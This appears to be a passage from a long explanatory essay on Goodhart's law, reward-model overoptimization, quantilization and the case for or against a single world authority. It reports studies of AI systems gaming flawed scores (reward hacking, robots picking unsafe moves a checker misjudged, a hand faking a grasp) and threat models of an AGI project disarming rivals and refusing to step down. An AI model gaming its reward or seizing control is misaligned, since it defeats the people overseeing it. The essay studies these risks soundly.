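If the errors were twice as large, this share would fall from a half to a fifth, and the winner would be worth about 1.5.

Selection is still worthwhile. A proposal worth 2.3 is among the best 1.1 percent, which is 6.5 bits of selection by true value, and choosing from a million proposals would raise the winner's average true value to 3.4. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, because Bayes's theorem shows how to correct for it. This foundation would correct by halving every score. It would then expect 2.3 instead of 4.6 and avoid disappointment, but it would fund the same proposal because the order of the scores wouldn't change. The correction can change the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others.

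### When huge errors are common

With a standard normal distribution, the chance of an error of 10 or more is about 1 in 10²³. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of stock market returns, the probability falls much more slowly as values get more extreme.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors in a score can eliminate the benefit of selecting for high scores. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of the options that reach the required score falls back to the average of all options as that score rises. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit.

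The difference comes from how a very high score is most likely to arise. With normal distributions, a score of 20 is much more likely to come from a true value of 10 and an error of 10 than from an error of 20 alone, so the winner has a high true value as well as a lucky error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, so it isn't evidence of a high true value.

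Suppose the foundation's scores are exactly right, except that one proposal in 10,000 has a typo that adds anywhere from a hundred to many millions of points. If any proposal has such a typo, the one whose typo adds the most points almost always wins, and its true value is 0 on average.

| Proposals | Chance that none has a mistake | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.5 |
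| 1,024 | 90% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0 |

The foundation does best with about a thousand proposals. With 100,000 it might as well choose at random.

It can do even worse if the errors depend on quality. Suppose reviewers agree about solid proposals but give wildly different scores to vague and worthless ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to worthless proposals, even if the errors follow a bell curve. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Whether or Where?* and confirmed it in simulations. In one simulation, a score that ranked options with 83 percent accuracy still led to worse choices as the number of options grew. High average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee good choices, because strong selection depends on the few options with the highest scores. When someone picks the best of 64, the winner comes from the top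 1 percent of all possible scores about half the time.

### Evidence from language models

Developers of language models often use a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when someone optimizes such a score too hard. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it compare about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

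One of their methods was *best-of-n* selection, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far this moves a system from its default behavior by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of how much likelier the chosen answers have become. For best-of-*n*, it is:

divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

An answer at the very top of the proxy's ranking becomes *n* times as likely as before, which accounts for the ln *n*. The winner is usually slightly below the very top, where the increase is smaller, and averaging over its possible positions subtracts (*n* − 1)/*n*. For the best of 1,024 answers, the divergence is 5.9 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), or 8.6 bits.

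As *n* grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the gold score's gain:

gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is largest when *d* = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to about 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with *n* up to 60,000. The gain declines slowly as *n* grows, because doubling *n* adds only about one bit of divergence. If the gain peaked at the best of 1,024, it would disappear at the best of roughly 50 billion. Their other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself and can move it much further from its default. The gold score also rose and then fell with this method,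 along a slightly different curve.

If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never have started to fall, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy might reward answers that are far too long. Heavy-tailed errors could also explain the fall, but when Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They suspect instead that the errors depend on quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for training methods that don't use a separate reward model.

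The gold model was itself only a stand-in for people, and people can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Newer results

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the danger varies widely by case. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about how often real judges disagree, results got worse when choosing the best of more than 16 answers. But when Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, they found a problem among the top-scoring answers in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all in writing computer code. One reward model did best when choosing between two programs, and correctness was 6 percentage points lower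 when it chose among 32. Three others always did worse than picking a program at random, by 8 to 17 points when choosing among 32.

These tests used only 32 answers per question, or 5 bits of selection, so they don't contradict the downturns that Gao and colleagues saw with far larger searches. Gui and colleagues themselves warn against extrapolating a rising curve, because a rare kind of error may appear only in larger searches.

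Mistakes matter more when a machine acts on them. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots that generated up to 75 possible movements at a time and carried out the one that a checking program scored highest. They deliberately made the checker err, for example by misjudging where objects were. Over 60 tasks, going from 1 option to 75 raised the share that the robots completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent with the flawed checker, and to 49.8 percent with a perfect one.

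So more selection helped on average, but it made results much worse on some tasks. In one that involved placing a banana, the share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 40 percent with 5 options to 80 percent with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked out this task because it showed the effect strongly, and they ran it only ten times at each setting. More generally, with more options, the robots more often chose unsafe movements that the checker had predicted to be safe, so no filter that relies on the same checker can catch them.

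In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimization a given amount of information can support. Suppose judges have compared *M* pairs of answers. Those pairs contain at most 2*M* different answers, and in the paper's model the comparisons give no information about any others. However hard someone optimizes, they can't expect to do better than the best of those 2*M*. If the answers' values are normally distributed, the expected value of that best answer is at most √(2 ln 2*M*) standard deviations above average, though the paper's exact formula gives a slightly higher limit.

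They tested this with a much larger gold model than the one from 2022 and up to 8,192 answers per question. As *M* went from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain each proxy could produce closely followed √(ln *M*). Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises √(ln *M*) by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxies, plain ln *M* fitted about equally well. In practice, a bigger search helps only if people also keep supplying more information about what they want.

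### Choosing at random from the top

One proposed remedy is to deliberately optimize less thoroughly. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested *quantilization*, which means choosing at random from the top share of options instead of always taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a machine that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

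A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary behavior, such as how people perform the task. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share *q*. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose people cause a disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of their actions will cause it at most once in 10,000 attempts, whereas a maximizer might cause it every time if the disaster scores well.

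This would also protect the foundation from its typing mistakes. Choosing at random from the top 1 percent gives an average true value of about 2.6, whether there are 10,000 proposals or ten million. That is a little lower than the average of 2.9 for the best of 1,024, but it doesn't collapse as the number of proposals grows.

The protection weakens when a quantilizer makes repeated choices. If it makes ten in a row, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. The method is also only as safe as that distribution. Finding something in its top billionth by random sampling takes about a billion tries. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the system it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, so it may not offer a much better tradeoff between power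 and safety.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple computer games where the proxy was misleading. In one of them, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system that maximized this made the robot fall over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1 percent of attempts. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey also showed that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the proxy may overestimate how well things are going but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. If the errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

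Khattar and colleagues tried a related method, which favored high-scoring movements without always taking the highest. With 75 options, the best settings raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points for two kinds of checker error and by about 1 point for the third, but no single setting was best for all three.

### Stopping early and keeping several measures

Developers can also stop optimizing before results on the real goal get worse. Many penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behavior, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could then raise its average score a lot by earning an enormous score on rare occasions, while hardly changing its overall behavior.

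It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising past the best point. Someone has to check the true value of at least a sample of results. Gui and colleagues did this with questions whose correct answers they knew, using half to choose a limit on *n* and the other half to test it. Compared with always taking the best of 32, the limits improved correctness by less than 1 percentage point across all 65 combinations, but by about 9 points in the six bad ones. Imposing a low limit everywhere would have lost gains in the many cases where more selection was helping.

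Using several measures makes it harder for an option to win through one lucky error. If the foundation averages the scores of four reviewers whose errors are independent, the highest-scoring of 1,024 options is worth about 2.9 instead of 2.3. But reviewers often share the same blind spots. If half the variance of their errors is shared, the figure is only about 2.5, and adding reviewers can't raise it above 2.7. Reward models have the same problem. Gui and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and others. According to its title, combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of their errors.

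Several measures also take more effort to collect than one, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Khattar and colleagues adjusted the weights that their checker gave to safety and to progress on the task. The adjustment helped a lot in one group of tasks near people, but it made both safety and completion worse overall under one kind of checker error.

### Institutions and civilizations

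The example of the 1,024 proposals also applies outside computing. Any institution that picks winners by an imperfect score should expect the winners to be worse than their scores suggest, and should be most suspicious of extreme scores when large errors are common. The measured curves apply more narrowly, because the formula from 2022 describes particular language models. A school can't use it to work out how much exam practice it takes before pupils start to learn less.

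Institutions also face problems that these experiments left out, because people respond to being measured. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a *causal* form of Goodhart's law, in which acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal. If teachers drill general test-taking skills, test scores become a weaker sign of what pupils know. In the *adversarial* form, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. In a possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers some distortion of this sort unavoidable.

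Most institutions, though, don't search very hard. A school board that compares 32 plans applies only 5 bits of selection, and it can change its targets when parents complain. Gao and colleagues calculated that regularly replacing a reward model with one based on fresh judgments would also help, but the benefit would grow only with the logarithm of the number of replacements. Competition can optimize a proxy much harder than a committee does, as it did when breeders selected chickens for fast growth.

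In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough machine with a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In their example, a machine manages the software of a power grid. If it acted at random, it would hardly ever get a change accepted, so it could do little damage. A machine that was extremely good at reducing recorded outages might, for example, disconnect the customers most likely to have one.

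Marklund and colleagues assume that pursuing an arbitrary goal competently is far worse than acting at random, which is close to the claim that value is fragile. They also assume that the objective never changes, though people often replace a target that has plainly failed. In their model, limiting the machine's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

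Finding the right amount of optimization would be much harder for a civilization than in a reward model experiment. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold model to check against and could repeat the experiment with a different *n*. A civilization has no gold model for the long-term future and can't rerun history. Quantilization would also be difficult for unprecedented decisions, such as how to divide up other star systems, because there is no ordinary behavior to sample from.

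## Does a good future need steering from a single center?

Competitors can all want to end a race and still keep going, because whoever stops first falls behind. One remedy is to give someone the power to make them all stop at once. This is premise 4 in its political sense, which holds that one or a few people or institutions must control the optimization, whatever it aims at.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses *singleton* to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a powerful machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom even counts a world without any government if all its cultures share the same basic values.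 A singleton can contain millions of people with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

A good singleton could solve problems that separate powers may be unable to solve. It could stop arms races, which are costly even if nobody starts a war. It could prevent a rush to settle space in which, according to Robin Hanson's model, the settlers burn up resources that everyone could have shared. It could also change the terms of competition so that giving up something valuable is no longer an advantage, much as a tax on a polluting dye can protect a river's fish. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because people have organized themselves into larger and larger units, from bands of hunters to nation states. That trend is some evidence that a singleton will form, but not that it would be good.

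### One bad invention

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. With today's population, that would be over 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

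Persuading some would-be attackers to change their minds would help surprisingly little. Suppose it takes between 1 and 8,000 attackers to devastate civilization, and the number is equally likely to lie in each of the 13 doublings in that range. Halving the number of would-be attackers then saves civilization only if the true number lies in the last doubling, from about 4,000 to 8,000, so the risk falls by about 8 percent. Bostrom estimates 5 to 10 percent from similar reasoning.

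His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, including a few that are destructive.

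He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom concludes that a general protection against black balls would need both very effective policing and strong global governance. Policing would stop the lone bomb-maker. Governance would deal with weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, and with states that refuse to police their own citizens. To show how far the policing might go, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to software that looks for suspicious behavior and alerts an officer. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

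He also argues that waiting for a clear warning could be fatal. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a blogger could explain a deadly laboratory result to the world within days of its publication. States might therefore build the system early and keep it on standby, though he admits that this would make oppression more likely.

Bostrom doesn't say that anyone should do this. He considers the hypothesis an open question and says only that its probability is an extra reason to want such powers, without judging whether the overall balance favors them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's argument also falls far short of supporting government of everything. It supports only the power to suppress a few acts that nearly everyone condemns and to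 settle the most dangerous disputes between states. But that power need not be legitimate, and Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower would in theory be enough.

### What a center can't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that everybody plans, so the dispute about economic planning is about whether one authority should do it for everyone. Much of the knowledge that planning requires is local and short-lived, such as which ship has room for more cargo this week or which machine is standing idle. A central office can't get this knowledge from statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality.

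Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. Suppose three factories use 100 tons each, and a mine closes, leaving them 100 tons short in total. Switching to another material would cost the first factory $2 for each kilogram of tin it gives up, the second $10 and the third $30. Once the price of tin has risen by slightly more than $2 per kilogram, the first factory switches, at a cost of $200,000, and the shortage is over. Its owner doesn't need to know that a mine has closed. A planner who knew about the mine but not about the three costs might cut everyone's supply by a third, at a cost of $1.4 million. The planner could ask the factories, but each would have a reason to exaggerate its cost of switching.

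Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might be the best judge of scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. His argument is therefore much stronger against central allocation of a material such as tin than against a central ban on a weapon.

Beff Jezos argues more broadly against control from the top. Officials rely on crude models of what their rules will do, and their information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy. If each of five levels passes on nine reports in ten correctly, only 59 percent reach the top intact. Complete surveillance wouldn't solve this, he says, because a society is too complex and chaotic for any model people can understand to capture. And if the few people at the top become corrupt, the levels below can't make up for it.

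The point about chaos goes too far. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, a controller held a chaotic system near its target by making small adjustments, although it had to keep monitoring the system. A society is far more complicated than the single number they controlled, but a center doesn't need to predict everything a society does in order to prevent one particular outcome. Unpredictability is also a problem for accelerationists, since nobody can foresee where a freely adapting market will end up. The point about corruption is harder to answer, because it applies even to a center with excellent information and a narrow task.

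### Defense without a center

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants technology to make a single center unnecessary. His program, d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that don't give a central authority more power. Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He set out the program in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

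Buterin restated the program in *d/acc* (2025) by explaining what goes wrong without each part. If technology spreads widely but favors attackers, the result is either catastrophe or a strong protector who takes over for good. If people only try to slow technology down, whoever cheats gets ahead. If they give a center control for safety, as with Bostrom's freedom tag, the center is often the source of the danger. He uses Covid as an example: government-funded research may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and coercive rules led to a political backlash. These cases show that central bodies make serious mistakes, but not that a world without them would have handled the pandemic better.

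He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which people have air filters, pocket virus testers and vaccine instructions that any modern clinic can follow. The pandemic dies out even though only 60 percent of people follow the advice to wear masks and stay at home when infected. Suppose each case would infect five others without filters and two with them. If 60 percent of infected people then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks, even if the other 40 percent ignore the advice. But the good behavior of 99.9999 percent of people would not be enough to protect against bombs made of glass and batteries.

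Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, but he points out that this doesn't solve the problem where attackers keep their advantage however far technology advances. How much Buterin's program can achieve therefore depends on the danger, and nobody knows which dangers are coming.

Buterin makes one large exception. If legal liability for harm proved too weak to control AI, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favored army or company. He regards this as a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

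This center would have one narrow power. The three bodies could stop the machines but couldn't tell anyone what to do with them. Even so, any one of the three could halt the world's AI by refusing to sign, and might use that power to demand other things.

In another essay, which ChainCatcher published in translation, Buterin writes that distance and the difficulty of organizing large groups used to limit how much power anyone could gather. He thinks these natural limits no longer hold. According to ForkLog, he proposes that every serious project plan how to keep power from building up inside it, just as it plans how to pay for itself.

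### When one AI project pulls ahead

A center might also arise without anyone voting for it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought, considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The project would decide whom its AI obeys. If the AI improved itself or its successors very quickly, the project might soon be able to disarm every other power and stop rivals from catching up. How likely this is depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and whether the project still needs outsiders such as chip suppliers. The note treats all of this as uncertain.

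If the project were a company and its AI obeyed the chief executive, one person could end up ruling the world. The company's government would probably step in first, but that government could then take power in the same way. Forethought thinks this danger strengthens the case for a project that several democracies run together, so that the others can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. The project's rules would expire after a set period, so that people could negotiate permanent ones later with better advice. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country could otherwise gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and guarantees of their independence, so they would have less reason to steal the technology or attack.

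Such a coalition would exclude most of the world. Forethought replies that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, and that expanding from there to everyone alive would multiply it by less than a hundred. But the number of people doesn't measure how varied their views are. Citizens of similar democracies may agree on a question that people elsewhere would answer differently.

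### Will people come to aim at the good?

It would matter less who held power if everyone who thought carefully enough reached the same correct values and acted on them. Even a world dictator might then create a mostly-great future, one worth at least half as much as the best feasible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of their draft readers believed this.

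They doubt this themselves. People agree today about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone is healthy and rich, as the shared track ends in Scott Alexander's train line analogy. People also sometimes agree because they are pressured to. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government.

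People may not come to share the same aims, whether or not moral truths exist. Such truths may be so strange that people learn them and don't care, or avoid learning them. If there are no moral truths, nothing in the world leads people with different starting points to the same answer. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that return.

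But a mostly-great future might not need everyone to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in a future where only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, find the correct view and then trade with the rest. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if we survive, from less than 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent.

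### A trade in galaxies

Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and doesn't care about anywhere else. A second group wants as much happiness as possible and values all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. At first, each group owns half of every galaxy. If value rises in proportion to the resources a group can use, the future is worth 0.5 to each group, where 1 is the best possible future.

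The first group then swaps its half of all the other galaxies for the second group's half of the Milky Way. The future is now worth 1 to the first group and 1 minus one 20-billionth to the second, and neither has had to change its mind. The trade works even if the second group starts with only a thousandth of every galaxy, because the first group still gains the last thousandth of the Milky Way in return for distant galaxies it has no use for.

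Groups that want the same things have less to trade. If two groups both want every galaxy, each for its own kind of bliss, neither gains by swapping one galaxy for another. To both gain, they would need a way of life that satisfied them both. This is sometimes possible, since a society could be both blissful and wise, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is unlikely when each group wants something very specific and always wants more of it.

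Threats can undo the gains from trade. Suppose that after the swap, a third group owns 5 percent of the galaxies and wants more for shrines to its leader. It threatens to fill its galaxies with suffering unless the second group, which owns the other 95 percent, hands over half of its galaxies. If each galaxy of suffering cancels out the good of ten happy ones, refusing leaves the second group with a future worth 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, while giving in leaves it with a slightly better 0.475. Either way, the future is no longer mostly great by the second group's standards.

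The result depends on how heavily suffering counts. If each galaxy of suffering cancels out only four happy ones, refusing leaves a future worth 0.75. In a footnote to the series, MacAskill estimates the right weight at roughly 4 to 10, which is consistent with either outcome.

Someone would have to prevent such threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, but they aren't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or that the system would last. A body that could enforce such a system everywhere would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's minimal sense. This middle route may therefore still need a center, though one that lets people choose their own futures as long as they don't ruin anyone else's.

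Concentrated power can also block trade by leaving nobody to trade with. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct view. If a single ruler takes over who is no more likely than anyone else to hold it, the chance that they do is 0.1 percent. With a thousand independent rulers picked at random, the chance that at least one holds it is 63 percent, and with ten thousand, at least one almost certainly does. Real rulers aren't a random sample, though, and people who seize power may be worse than average.

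Democracy doesn't remove the problem either. If most voters belong to the group that cares only about the Milky Way, they might ban settling other galaxies because they find it distasteful. They would lose nothing from the ban, but the second group would lose practically everything it hoped for.

### Mistrust and the wish for control

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a rough calculation against gathering as much power as possible, which people might decide to do if they expect neither agreement nor fair trade. If nobody's values ever converge, and a person with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold, then by their assumptions the value of the future, as that person sees it, rises by about one part in a million. If values instead converge widely, so that a surviving future is worth 0.1 on average, raising the chance of survival by only 1 in 100,000 is worth just as much.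 They think a life's work could achieve more than that without pursuing power. The figures are guesses, and the conclusion would not hold for someone who already had a realistic chance of ruling the world.

Carlsmith worries about the attitude behind such ambitions. In the last essay of a series on control and AI, he writes that the mistrust he calls deep atheism can lead people to seek ever more control over everything unlike themselves. If nature can't be trusted, it seems prudent to control it. The same reasoning applies to machines, to other people's values and to whatever future generations may decide. Someone guided only by mistrust has no reason to stop, because anything still outside their control looks like a threat.

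He suggests balancing it with gentleness, respect for other people's boundaries and more willingness to let things be. But he warns against overdoing this. Smallpox and cancer are simply bad, and people were right to fight them. He also praises strength and competence, and reminds readers of a man who lived among grizzly bears and was eventually eaten by one. His worry is therefore a reason to ask for evidence of a particular danger before seeking control, and to be suspicious of plans whose need for control never ends, but not a reason to reject every kind of control.

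### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how severe future races will be. Bostrom points out that the Cold War superpowers feared nuclear annihilation for decades and still got rid of only some of their weapons. Buterin counts the limited spread of those weapons as a success so far, and Bostrom agrees that treaties helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine. Both superpowers also supported the eradication of smallpox, since neither gained from keeping the disease around. Separate powers can cooperate when holdouts gain little and can't ruin the result. The case for a single center is strongest for a technology that lets one holdout dominate or destroy the rest.

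People also disagree about how much a center could know, and this depends on its task. Inspectors can look for uranium plants without understanding a country's economy. To catch people who make bombs from glass and batteries, they would have to watch everyone, and a center that decided what the whole economy should produce would need the local knowledge Hayek described. A center that keeps taking on new tasks will therefore tend to do them less well, even if its officials are honest.

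The remaining difference concerns mistakes that nobody can undo. When a country adopts a ruinous system, its people can leave, and the country can copy its neighbors or lose to them. Bostrom concedes that these corrections don't work on a bad singleton, which might use surveillance to last forever. Suppose each country has a 5 percent chance of going bad in any century and usually recovers within another. About 5 percent of countries are then in a bad state at any time. A singleton with the same chance of going bad but no chance of recovery has about a 40 percent chance of going bad within a thousand years. A divided world that runs a 5 percent risk of destroying itself each century has the same 40 percent chance of doing so in that time. The danger of permanent mistakes therefore doesn't favor either side until someone can say which risk is larger.

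Forethought proposes temporary rules to avoid both. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, an international consortium that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, under interim terms that they replaced some years later. But Intelsat had no power over those governments, whereas a project that could disarm every government might refuse to step down when its term ended.
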